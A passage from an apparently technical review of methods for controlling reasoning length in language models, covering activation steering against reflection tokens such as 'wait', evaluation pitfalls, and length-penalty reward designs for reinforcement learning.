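Suppressing reflection lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 3.8 points, which suggests that reflection is not a major cause of wrong answers. Increasing reflection helped slightly or not at all, and used 33% to 75% more tokens. SEAL, however, showed small gains from suppression with random sampling, so moderate suppression probably has little effect on average accuracy for these problems. It is still useful for saving tokens, especially with the stronger models.

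On GSM8K, steering at a strength of −0.96 removed 76% of a 7-billion-parameter model's reflection tokens, but also 34% of its other reasoning tokens. Steering only at the start of each step, much as SEAL does, kept accuracy on GSM8K close to the baseline. Steering at every token sharply reduced accuracy at strengths below −0.2 or above +0.3.

Much reflection is redundant because it only confirms an answer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted the points at which three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer and could plausibly have stopped. The average trace contained about eight proposals, but about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer. In the remaining traces, reflection could correct a wrong answer or replace a correct one with a wrong one.

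### Penalising words such as "wait"

A simpler way to discourage reflection or transitions is to make the words that introduce them less likely. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, used this approach against underthinking. During the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, their method lowers the raw scores of words such as "alternatively":

new score = old score − 3

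This reduces the odds of such a word, relative to an unpenalised one, to about 5% (e⁻³) of their previous value. After 600 tokens, the model can change approach freely. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, while DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. A prompt telling DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy to 72.4%.

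The researchers wanted to know whether wrong answers came from abandoning good ideas or from failing to understand the problems. They had two other models judge whether each line of thought could lead to the right answer, and found at least one promising thought in more than 70% of wrong responses. But in a check on 90 responses, the judges wrongly approved about 18% of bad thoughts. If those errors were independent, the judges would have an 87% chance of approving at least one thought in a response with ten bad ones. The accuracy gains are therefore better evidence that switching thoughts too soon sometimes does harm.

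Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, went further with NoWait, which almost entirely prevents a model from using a list of words that includes "wait", "hmm", "check" and "but". QwQ-32B's responses on AIME 2025 became 31% shorter, and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%, a difference of only two correct answers over five runs of 30 problems. Accuracy fell on some other tasks. For example, a model that reasons about images scored 7.3 points lower on EMMA-mini, a visual reasoning test, while using 60% fewer tokens.

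The ban does not remove all reflection. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected a solution to an equation as invalid without using any banned words.

Penalties can save so many tokens partly because reflection words tend to lead to more reflection words. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), inserting one "wait" made further uses of the word up to 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions. Penalising "wait" and similar words saved a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 1,000 tokens per response with little loss of accuracy.

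The SEAL paper compares its steering method with a penalty on both reflection and transition words. On MATH-500, the penalty raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 76.6%, against 78.0% for SEAL. On LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.3% with the penalty and 51.7% with SEAL. The penalty also increased the number of checks and changes of approach phrased in other words, such as "let me double-check", whereas SEAL reduced them.

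This is good evidence that SEAL's vector represents more than a few individual words. But SEAL's practical advantage over the penalty is not always large. With random sampling, QwQ-32B scored 92.1% on MATH-500 with the penalty and 92.5% with SEAL, using almost the same number of tokens. The penalty is also easier to apply, because it needs access only to next-token scores, not activations.

### Vectors for separate behaviours

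SEAL uses one direction for both checking and changing approach. Venhoff and colleagues looked for separate directions, using GPT-4o's labels for six behaviours. In one labelled trace, the model tries to solve a riddle about something that has cities but no houses. Its remark that an idea "might be a stretch" counts as uncertainty, and its suggestion that the answer only *displays* cities counts as backtracking.

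The researchers built steering vectors for adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. They did not build vectors for starting the task or deduction, which are not specific to reasoning models. They could have chosen a layer for each vector with activation patching, which involves adding the vector at each layer in turn, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change. This is slow because every layer and passage needs a separate run.

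Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient, g, which gives the rate at which the output measure changes with each number in the activation:

estimated effect = v · g

Suppose v is (3, 1) and g is (0.02, −0.01). The estimated effect is 3 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.05. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all layers, so the researchers could compare layers with little computation. They averaged the size of the effect over the labelled passages and chose the layer with the highest average. They skipped early layers where the vectors closely resembled the model's representations of particular words.

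In the distilled Llama model, the same layer scored highest for all four behaviours. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same layer scored highest for every behaviour except adding knowledge. A high score shows that a vector strongly affects the next token, but not that it increases backtracking or uncertainty, so the researchers also had to steer the models and read their output.

On the 50 test tasks, the other vectors generally controlled their target behaviours, as the backtracking vector did. Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but those for uncertainty and backtracking overlapped moderately, which makes sense because a model often expresses doubt before it changes approach. Suppressing one may therefore partly suppress the other.

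The test measured only how often each behaviour occurred. Responses stopped at 1,000 tokens, so many would have ended before the model reached an answer, and some tasks, such as those in creative problem solving, may not have a single correct answer. A vector that removes only pointless backtracking would get the same result in this test as one that stops the model from correcting its mistakes.

Ward, Lin and colleagues later examined where the backtracking direction comes from. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), they found a direction in the original Llama model that causes backtracking when added to the distilled reasoning model, but not when added to the original. Training on reasoning traces therefore seems to have given an existing direction a new function. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) extracted such directions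 from the activations of whole steps, without human labels or behaviours chosen in advance, and could use them to increase or reduce reflection.

### Increasing reflection

Researchers who want efficiency usually try to suppress reflection, but a model that accepts its own mistakes needs more of it. Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, studied three levels of reflection in two small models not trained as reasoning models. They gave each model a school arithmetic problem with a worked solution containing a deliberate mistake, then added one of several cues.

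| Level of reflection | Cues | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Gemma3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Answer", "Result", "Output" | 5.1% | 14.7% |
| Intrinsic | An end-of-text token, "#", "%" | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| Triggered | "Wait", "Alternatively", "Check" | 39.7% | 58.6% |

For any two levels, the researchers averaged the activations at the cue for each level and subtracted the lower level's average from the higher one's. They added the resulting vector to increase reflection or subtracted it to reduce reflection, intervening only once, at the cue and in a single layer.

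Accuracy generally moved in the intended direction, but adding the vector helped less than an explicit cue such as "Wait", and suppressing reflection had a larger effect than increasing it. Baseline accuracy may partly explain that asymmetry. With a neutral cue, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 10 points lower than when reflection was triggered but 24 points higher than without reflection, so its accuracy had more room to fall than to rise.

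The researchers also used the vectors to find new cues by looking for words that changed the activations in nearly the same way as "Wait" and the other triggers. For Gemma3-4B, they found "Oops", which gave 70.3% accuracy, more than any of the three original triggers. For Qwen2.5-3B, when they instead chose words by the similarity of their input representations, they found "Await", which gave only 23.7%.

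These experiments favour reflection because every worked solution contains a mistake. They don't show how often the same intervention would lead a model to abandon a correct solution. The lowest level also requires an immediate answer, which prevents the model from doing further calculation as well as from checking the existing one.

Steering can also increase reflection in reasoning models, as Yan and colleagues' tests with positive strengths show. Zhang, Wu and colleagues steered only some of the attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention component. They chose the heads whose activations best distinguished straightforward derivation from checking and changes of approach. In one example, a 17-step trace shrank to 12 steps when they suppressed checking and changes of approach and grew to 45 when they strengthened them, with the same correct answer each time. Across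 100 problems, steering the heads whose activations least distinguished the two kinds of reasoning barely changed the number of steps.

### Steering through confidence

A model may check its work because it is unsure of the answer. Cheng and colleagues tested this by looking for a direction in the model's activations that represents confidence. After each proposed answer, they added a sentence asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings.

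Adding this confidence vector at a proposed answer made words such as "wait" less likely to come next, and subtracting it made them more likely. A vector built directly from the difference between final and earlier proposals had about as large an effect. The two vectors were almost at right angles, so more than one direction seems to control backtracking. The second vector, however, had little effect on the confidence ratings.

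The researchers also steered everything the model wrote after an early proposal. Steering toward more confidence shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens and removed about four further proposals, while steering toward less confidence added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed little at the steering strengths they selected.

When the intervention starts seems to matter. When the researchers increased confidence from the first token, responses became 8% to 20% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, but only to 79.2% when they waited until it had written 5,000 tokens. These differences are only a few responses out of 120, and a distilled Qwen model did worse on the same test with the delay than without it. On average across the five tests, though, waiting reduced the loss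 of accuracy for all three models, but it saved only about a third to a half as many tokens.

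## Testing and cleaning a steering vector

A steering vector is an average over examples, so it inherits their faults. Some examples may have the wrong label, or the two groups of examples may differ in more than the behaviour that researchers want to control. Even a good vector can do harm if it is applied at the wrong layer or too strongly, and a weak experiment can miss all of these problems.

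### Wrong labels

SEAL, Chen and colleagues' method for suppressing reflection and changes of approach, labels steps by their wording, so a step that begins with "Wait" counts as reflection. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues tested such labels in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, from April 2026. They took 541 points that keywords had marked as reflection or transition in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 problems. From the text before each point, the model wrote ten new continuations of up to 128 tokens:

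stability score = continuations that show the behaviour again / 10

At 292 of the points, the model didn't reflect in any of the continuations. The average score was 0.167. Only 36 points scored 0.8 or more, so 93.3% did not reliably reproduce the behaviour. Not all of these unreliable points were wrong, though. At 213 of them the model reflected in some continuations, so it had at least a weak tendency to do so.

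The repair is to build the vector from the 36 stable points only. The argument for it treats each activation as a sum:

activation at a marked point = z × reflection direction + context + noise

Here z is 1 if the model is committed to reflecting at that point and 0 if it isn't. The reflection direction has an average weight of about 0.167 over all the points and about 0.9 over the stable points, which is 5.4 times as much. Suppose the reflection direction is (6, 0) and everything else averages to (0, 2). Averaging over all the points then gives (1, 2), which is mostly something other than reflection, while averaging over the stable points gives (5.4, 2). Making the first vector longer would not help, because the unwanted part would grow by the same factor.

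The researchers also built five vectors from random sets of points, each the same size as the stable set. With responses limited to 1,024 tokens, these vectors averaged 42.5% on MATH-500, compared with 42.6% for the vector built from all 541 points and 49.6% for the one built from the stable points. The gain therefore comes from which points they kept. But the result also casts doubt on the idea that filtering helps by removing random noise. Averaging over a fifteenth as many points should make such noise almost four times as large, yet accuracy barely changed. Perhaps the unstable points differ from execution steps in some other consistent way, such as where they occur in the trace, which averaging would not cancel.

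Zhuang and colleagues also removed four directions that mostly reflect the question's subject, which added 0.8 points to the gain from filtering. In the main test, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model scored 60.8% without steering, 73.4% with SEAL and 78.4% with the cleaned vector. The cleaned vector suppressed reflection words about as strongly as SEAL's. It also beat SEAL on two related models, by five and six points.

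### Mixed signals

Correct labels are not enough if the two groups of examples differ in several ways at once. *Reflection Steering*, from August 2026, tries to remove the part of the direction that belongs to reasoning in general. Starting from the usual difference of averages, the researchers keep only the part, d, that lies in the main directions along which activations vary. They then take the average of all the activations, from both groups, as a rough stand-in for general reasoning. With μ as that average, rescaled to length one, the cleaned direction is:

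d − (μ · d) μ

In the toy example from the start of this report, checking steps averaged (5, 4) and plain derivation averaged (2, 3), so the difference was (3, 1). The average of both groups is (3.5, 3.5), which points along (1, 1). The projection of the difference onto this direction is (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1).

While the model runs, the method shrinks the component that is already there instead of adding a fixed amount. With d now the cleaned direction at length one:

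h ← h − (1 − α) (d · h) d

At α = 1 nothing changes, and at α = 0 the component disappears. For example, an activation of (6, 2) contains two copies of (1, −1). At α = 0.7 the method removes 30% of that component, leaving (5.4, 2.6). An activation of (5, 5) contains no copies, so it doesn't change.

Across three Qwen models and two benchmarks, this saved an average of 16.9% of thinking tokens, ranging from 6.6% to 26.4%. The researchers also ran two earlier methods on their main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. ReflCtrl, by Yan and colleagues, adds a reflection vector at the start of each step, and CREST, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, steers selected attention heads.

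| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95.1%, 4,679 tokens | 71.9%, 7,091 tokens |
| CREST | 94.8%, 5,052 tokens | 68.5%, 6,849 tokens |
| ReflCtrl | 94.1%, 4,031 tokens | 70.4%, 5,836 tokens |
| Reflection Steering | 94.9%, 3,657 tokens | 70.4%, 5,605 tokens |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers chose α = 0.7 for it after seeing the results but ran the other methods at their default settings.

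How much the cleaning contributes is also unclear. Without it, accuracy on GPQA fell from 70.7% to 67.2% in a single run, but the saving rose from 20.9% to 43.4%. The uncleaned vector, applied at a lower strength, might have done as well as the cleaned one. It overlapped with the general average by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, that average is probably a large part of every activation, so even a small overlap could remove something useful at every token.

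Manifold Steering addresses a different contaminant, the random error from estimating a vector with thousands of dimensions from few examples. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, collected questions on which all five of a model's responses ran past 16,000 tokens and were full of hesitation words, and questions on which all five stayed under 1,000 tokens with no such words. They computed the difference between the average activations for the two sets, using about 100 examples of each. Small errors in thousands of dimensions can add up to a large one, so they kept only the part of the vector that lies along the main directions of variation in the activations. Ten directions accounted for more than 70% of that variation. With the resulting vector, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model used 42% fewer tokens on MATH-500,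 and its accuracy went from 88.2% to 88.4%.

This projection can't remove unwanted differences that lie within the main directions, and there is probably at least one. The activations for overthinking come from the word "wait" deep inside a long trace, while those for concise reasoning come from the end of the question, before the model has written anything. The vector must therefore reflect differences in position and difficulty as well as overthinking.

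### Directions from paired and edited texts

One way to keep the subject matter out of a vector is to compare two solutions to the same question. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) did this for 50 questions. They ran the model's own wordy trace and a terse, mostly mathematical one by GPT-4o through the model, then subtracted the activations at the last token. Steering shortened the same 7-billion-parameter model's traces on MATH-500 from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy stayed at about 89%. A vector from GSM8K questions pointed in nearly the same direction and worked almost as well on MATH-500. The researchers also report that an 8-billion-parameter model ran 2.73 times as fast on MATH-500. That figure is odd, because its traces became only 34% shorter, which would make it about 1.5 times as fast.

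*VERS*, from November 2026, builds the vector by editing text. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Just before a check, the description tends to end with a prediction that the model will express doubt. The method replaces this prediction with one that the derivation continues, along the lines of "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows", and computes:

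v = activation rebuilt from the edited text − activation rebuilt from the original text

The steering vector is the average over 35 points in a single trace. Its author, Ihor Vitenko, first tested whether the wording of an edit matters by applying single edits at low strength, and found that the effect depended on the meaning of the text. At 200 points where the model was about to write "Wait", it expressed doubt 96.5% of the time without steering, 94.1% with a random vector of the same length and 74.2% with an edit towards continuing. At ordinary paragraph breaks, an edit towards doubt raised the rate of doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%, while a random vector lowered it slightly.

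Building the vector takes only one trace, but training the autoencoder took about 900,000 text positions. It reproduces only about 30% of the variation in activations from reasoning traces, compared with 63% for web pages and chats. Vitenko did not test whether two hand-written sentences, with no description of a real activation, would produce an equally good vector.

### The wrong layer

A change to one layer passes through all the later ones, and it can grow on the way. To measure this, the *Reflection Steering* researchers kept the text of five traces fixed, edited one layer at a time and calculated:

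gain = size of the change at the final layer / size of the change at the edited layer

The gain was above one for 43 of 44 layers, and edits at earlier layers tended to grow more. Part of this growth may be harmless, since activations usually get larger from layer to layer. The effect on answers is better evidence of harm. When the researchers steered every candidate layer instead of a chosen 14, the saving on GPQA rose by only 1.2 percentage points and accuracy fell by four points.

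The layers were chosen by steering each one alone on 20 problems at three strengths. A layer passed if steering it made reflection words rarer at every strength, reduced them further as the strength increased, and never made the model collapse into repetition. Only two of 34 layers passed in Qwen3-8B, which may explain why the method saved less on that model than on the others.

A simpler search over layers may often be enough. Chen and colleagues got their best results in the middle-to-late layers across models and tasks. In the *VERS* tests on Qwen3-8B, layers 22 to 30 behaved similarly and layer 18 had too little effect.

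### Too much strength

When Huang and colleagues increased the strength (α) of their unprojected vector, responses at first got shorter, but past α = 1.5 they got longer again. Asked what power of 4 equals 8, the model answered with a one followed by an endless run of zeros. The researchers attribute this to noise in the vector. But their method subtracts α times the activation's component along the vector, so α = 1 removes that component and any higher value reverses its direction. Even a clean vector would therefore be likely to cause some problems above α = 1.

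*Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a general explanation for such failures. Training leaves a model's activations in a limited region, and the later layers have only learned to process activations from that region. Adding a steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, so a strong enough vector always moves it outside the region.

Average length is a poor warning sign because a few endless loops can offset the tokens saved by many shorter responses, and even a moderate number of loops can go unnoticed. On MATH-500, *Reflection Steering* used an average of 3,292 tokens at α = 0.3. With the component removed entirely, it used 3,439, and 1.1% of responses collapsed. The share of responses that reach the token limit is more informative. When the *VERS* vector was twice as long as the activation, a 235-billion-parameter model hit the limit in 39% of its responses. The text can also show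 signs of trouble. At half that strength, the 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses to hard problems.

Researchers usually find a safe strength by trial and error, but Azizi and colleagues derived a formula. It limits how far steering may change the probabilities of the next token, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. For a vector of length one, leaving out a correction for curvature, the limit is:

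maximum strength = 2 × √ε / a

Here ε is the permitted divergence, set to 0.001, and a is how far the raw token scores move per unit of strength. If a is 0.2, the maximum strength is 2 × 0.0316 / 0.2 = 0.32. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the computed value was close to the strength at which accuracy began to fall. However, when *Steer2Edit* (2026) retested the method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the computed strength didn't meaningfully change accuracy or length. The formula keeps the change at each token small but doesn't ensure that it is large enough to be useful.

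### Baselines that loops and token limits lower

Without steering, the same distilled 7-billion-parameter model scores 85.8% on MATH-500 in the main SEAL tests and 92.9% in Lin and colleagues' tests of fast and slow steering. That 7.1-point gap is about twice the 3.6 points that SEAL added to the model's score.

Decoding is one cause. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token. If a passage repeats, another repetition becomes more likely, and a greedy model can't break out of the loop. It writes until it reaches the token limit and gets no credit, even if it had solved the problem earlier. Sampling sometimes draws a different token, which can end the loop. Lin and colleagues used sampling, with a high limit of 32,768 tokens.

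A low token limit has a similar effect, even without loops. Suppose a model would solve 90 of 100 problems if it could finish, but 25 of those solutions take between 4,500 and 6,000 tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scores 65. Now suppose a steering vector shortens every trace by a third but makes five of the 90 correct answers wrong. The 25 long solutions now fit, so the score rises to 85. Steering appears to have added 20 points, but without the limit it would have lowered the score from 90 to 85.

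The published results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fit this explanation well. Each row compares the model with and without SEAL, or a close reimplementation of it, on MATH-500.

| Test | Decoding or token limit | No steering | SEAL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Greedy, 1,024 tokens | 18.2% | 42.6% | +24.4 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Greedy, 4,096 tokens | 60.8% | 73.4% | +12.6 |
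| Chen and colleagues | Greedy | 67.0% | 78.0% | +11.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | 16,384 tokens | 76.4% | 77.8% | +1.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Sampling | 79.9% | 81.6% | +1.7 |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | 32,768 tokens | 84.0% | 81.6% | −2.4 |

Steering adds less when the baseline is stronger. SEAL brings the model to 78.0% with greedy decoding, while sampling without steering brings it to 79.9%. Stability filtering reaches a similar 78.4%. Filtering did beat SEAL under identical conditions, but responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, so it may have scored higher only because more responses finished. In that test, an instruction to reflect less was enough alone to raise the score from 60.8% to 67.2%.

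Chen and colleagues' sampling results partly address this concern. Averaged over three runs, SEAL still added 1.4 to 1.7 points on MATH-500 for all three models. On LiveCodeBench's coding problems, it added 2.6 points for the smallest model and 6.6 for each of the others. These coding gains are hard to attribute to greedy loops, but coding responses average 5,600 to 7,600 tokens, so a token limit could still contribute.

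Comparing rows across papers can also mislead, because papers can differ in how they generate and grade responses. Azizi and colleagues sampled their own responses, but their figures for SEAL on the 7-billion-parameter model are identical to those SEAL published with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B scores 97.4% on MATH-500 in Lin and colleagues' tests but 75.6% in *Reflection Steering*, with the same sampling settings and token limit. A likely reason is strict grading that counts unreadable answers as wrong.

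### Controls for a convincing test

Replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal size tests whether the vector's direction matters or any disturbance would have the same effect. In the *VERS* tests, three random vectors applied with the same strength and timing made responses on MATH-500 5% to 8% longer, while the real vector made them 31% shorter. This control is especially important with greedy decoding, where an arbitrary nudge might be enough to break a loop. Zhuang and colleagues' comparison with random sets of points is a narrower test, because every vector in it came from marked reflections.

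The test problems should not be used to build or tune the vector. Azizi and colleagues drew their 50 questions from the datasets they tested on, and Huang and colleagues used MATH-500 to choose the strength for their 7-billion-parameter model. The *Reflection Steering* direction came from the first 150 problems of MATH-500. Reassuringly, the method saved slightly more on the other 350 problems (23.4%) than on the whole set (21.8%), with no loss of accuracy.

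Testing on unseen problems can still miss a steering vector's harm if the problems are too easy. On MATH-500, the *VERS* vector did not lower accuracy at the lowest difficulty level but lowered it by 8.2 points at the highest. On 128 competition problems, it lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by seven points and saved only 14% of the tokens. Even the 235-billion-parameter model lost 5.6 points. Vitenko tried to preserve useful checks by training a classifier on the activations to predict them. The classifier was fairly accurate, but skipping the steering wherever a useful check was predicted preserved no more accuracy than skipping it at random equally often.

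Methods should also be compared at the same token count. On the full GSM8K test, VERS saved 45.8% of tokens and lost 0.82 points of accuracy, while a prompt asking for concise solutions saved 34.9% and lost 0.09. Steering a random 76% of the questions would reduce the VERS saving to 34.9% and the expected loss to about 0.6 points, so the prompt looks slightly better at equal token use. On MATH-500, an ordinary difference-of-means vector saved 20.1% and lost 1.45 points. By the same calculation, VERS would lose about 2.0 points for that saving. These differences are within the margin of error, but they leave little reason to prefer VERS, the more complicated method, on these tests. Token counts should also include discarded text, such as the trial answers written by DEER, the early-exit method.

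A single run can mislead even on 500 problems. The accuracy of *Reflection Steering* on MATH-500 had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three random seeds, about as large as many of the differences papers report. Single runs are even less reliable on small tests. Huang and colleagues' most striking gain, from 33.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, amounts to five problems.

A small test will miss most losses of accuracy, so failing to find a loss doesn't show that there is none. An equivalence test, or a one-sided non-inferiority test, sets the largest acceptable loss in advance and checks whether the data rule out anything bigger. With a margin of one point, *Reflection Steering* passed on MATH-500, where accuracy changed by −0.13 points with a 90% interval from −0.60 to +0.33. It did not pass on GPQA, where the interval ran from −4.38 to +1.18. On 500 fresh problems, with every setting fixed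 in advance, it used 21.0% fewer tokens and lost 0.60 points of accuracy, but it did not pass because a loss of up to 1.69 points remained possible. *VERS* used a margin of two points and passed on GSM8K with an interval from −1.42 to −0.21. Since that interval excludes zero, the vector almost certainly does reduce accuracy, and the test shows only that the loss is smaller than two points.

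## Training a model to follow an effort setting or to choose its own

Steering needs a vector, a strength and access to the activations every time the model runs. Developers who can train the model can instead change its reward so that it learns to write less, to write as much as the user requests, or to decide when to reason. They usually start with a length penalty.

### How a length penalty can favour wrong answers

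The plainest version deducts a fixed amount for every thinking token:

reward = correctness − λ × thinking tokens

Suppose the reward is correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus λ times the number of tokens, with λ = 0.0001. A right answer after 15,000 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while a wrong answer after 500 tokens gets −0.05. Training then makes the quick wrong answer more likely and the slow right one less likely.

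Lowering λ to 0.00002 fixes this comparison, because the right answer now earns 0.7 and the wrong one −0.01. It doesn't help when every attempt at a problem fails, because GRPO scores each response relative to its group and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels λ. Four wrong answers with 500, 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 tokens earn rewards of −0.01, −0.10, −0.20 and −0.30, which GRPO turns into scores of +1.14, +0.42, −0.38 and −1.18. A single right answer among four would score +1.50 without a length penalty. The model therefore learns to guess quickly on the problems that it finds hardest.

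In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure in Qwen3-1.7B. Every run in the table gave correct answers a bonus for being short, but the runs differed in β, the weight of a length term for wrong answers. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500, where the model started at 88.8% and 5,553 tokens.

| β | After 400 steps | After 800 steps | After 1,200 steps |
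|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

The researchers conclude that a length penalty on wrong answers leads to collapse if it changes continuously with length, but is largely stable if it depends only on whether a response crosses a threshold. These runs are weak evidence for the first claim. All three runs with a continuous penalty collapsed, but so did one of the two without it, and if every run had an even chance of collapsing, all three would collapse one time in eight. The printed reward also deducts most from *short* wrong answers, while the researchers' explanation describes the opposite penalty, so either the formula has a sign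 error or the explanation doesn't fit the experiment. The table does show clearly that a bonus for short right answers can be enough to ruin a model, and that the damage may appear only after hundreds of steps of apparent success.

### Penalties that depend on the answer and the problem

The commonest repair is to penalise only right answers. If the reward for a right answer is 1 − γ × tokens, a form that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses, a right answer with more than 1/γ tokens still earns less than a wrong one. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid this by limiting the deduction:

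reward for a right answer = 1 − α × σ((tokens − average) / standard deviation)

The average and standard deviation come from the model's right answers to the same problem. The S-shaped function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is below 1, so every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Suppose α is 0.2, and right answers to a problem average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000. A right answer with 3,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.95, and one with 6,000 gets 0.82. A harder problem whose right answers average 12,000 tokens has its own average and standard deviation, so its longer solutions don't lose more reward.

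After only 100 training steps, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K with similar accuracy, 30% fewer on MATH with accuracy about one point lower, and 16% fewer on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy. Token use fell most on the easiest problems, although the reward had no explicit term for difficulty.

A weakness of a relative standard is that the average falls as responses get shorter, so the pressure to shorten never ends. Lee and colleagues blame this kind of over-compression for the collapse of their second run with β = 0. Their own method weakens the bonus whenever accuracy drops, and it cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62% with about the same accuracy.

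Other methods still adjust the reward for wrong answers by length. In *ERR+* (2026), a wrong answer loses reward for being longer than its group's average but gains nothing for being shorter. This removes the bonus for a quick guess, but still ranks long failed attempts below short ones. AutoThink, one of the methods in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), instead gives wrong answers more reward for being longer.

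A penalty can also depend on how often the model solves the problem. The adaptive length penalty, or ALP, deducts:

penalty = β × tokens × max(share of attempts that are right, 1 / number of attempts)

With 16 attempts and β = 0.00002, a 10,000-token response loses 0.19 if 15 of the attempts are right, but 0.01 if only one is.

*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small open model from the recruitment company Boss Zhipin, combines this idea with a separate budget for each problem. The developers collected right answers from earlier versions of the model and set the budget, b, at their median length. The budget then stays fixed, so unlike a group average it can't shrink along with the responses. The penalty is:

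penalty = α × p × (tokens − b) / (maximum tokens − b)

Here p is the share of current attempts that are correct, and responses within the budget lose nothing. Suppose α is 0.5, the budget is 4,000 tokens and the maximum is 20,000. A response with 12,000 tokens is halfway between the budget and the maximum, so it loses 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.23 on a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 0.03 on one it solves 10% of the time. If every attempt fails, p and the penalty are both zero, which prevents the model from learning to prefer the shortest of several wrong answers. Training alternates between phases with and without the penalty so that the model keeps exploring longer solutions.

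On six benchmarks, the finished model was more accurate and used fewer tokens than it had before reinforcement learning, but much of the shortening came before the length penalty was introduced. An earlier stage, which rewarded well-formed responses without repetition, had already cut the average response on LiveCodeBench from 25,905 tokens to 15,182 and raised accuracy from 65.5% to 72.1%.

According to *APR* (2026), ShorterBetter sets its length budget from the shortest right answer in each group, which could let one lucky guess determine the target. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the length term rewards longer responses on questions where long reasoning has been more accurate than short reasoning, and penalises them where short reasoning has been more accurate. The term is so large that, on a question that favours long reasoning, a wrong answer of maximum length receives a reward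 of 1.0, nearly as much as the 1.1 for a right answer a tenth as long.

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with several length penalties at different strengths. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. For Qwen3-1.7B, though, training without a penalty did as well as the best penalised version or slightly better.

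The researchers also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. It was right more often as reasoning grew longer, even where the accuracy of single answers levelled off or fell. Longer reasoning also made more of the individual answers differ from the most common one. A moderate penalty therefore suits a user who takes one answer, while someone who takes a vote over many may do better with longer traces.

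### Training to a stated token target

All of these penalties fix the balance between length and accuracy during training. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, leave the choice to the user. They add an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training problem and reward the model for following it:

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target − tokens|

With a target of 1,000 tokens, a right answer after 3,000 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens gets 0. The order can reverse if the right answer is far enough from the target length. With a target of 100 tokens, a right answer after 4,000 tokens gets −0.17, less than a wrong answer of the requested length.

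This version also makes the model fill up its allowance on easy problems. The researchers therefore trained a second version, L1-Max, which treats the target as an upper limit:

reward for a right answer = 0.5 + 0.0003 × (target − tokens), kept between 0 and 1

Wrong answers score 0. With a target of 2,000 tokens, right answers that use 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A right answer that runs slightly over the target therefore scores higher than a wrong answer, and a right answer that finishes early scores higher still.

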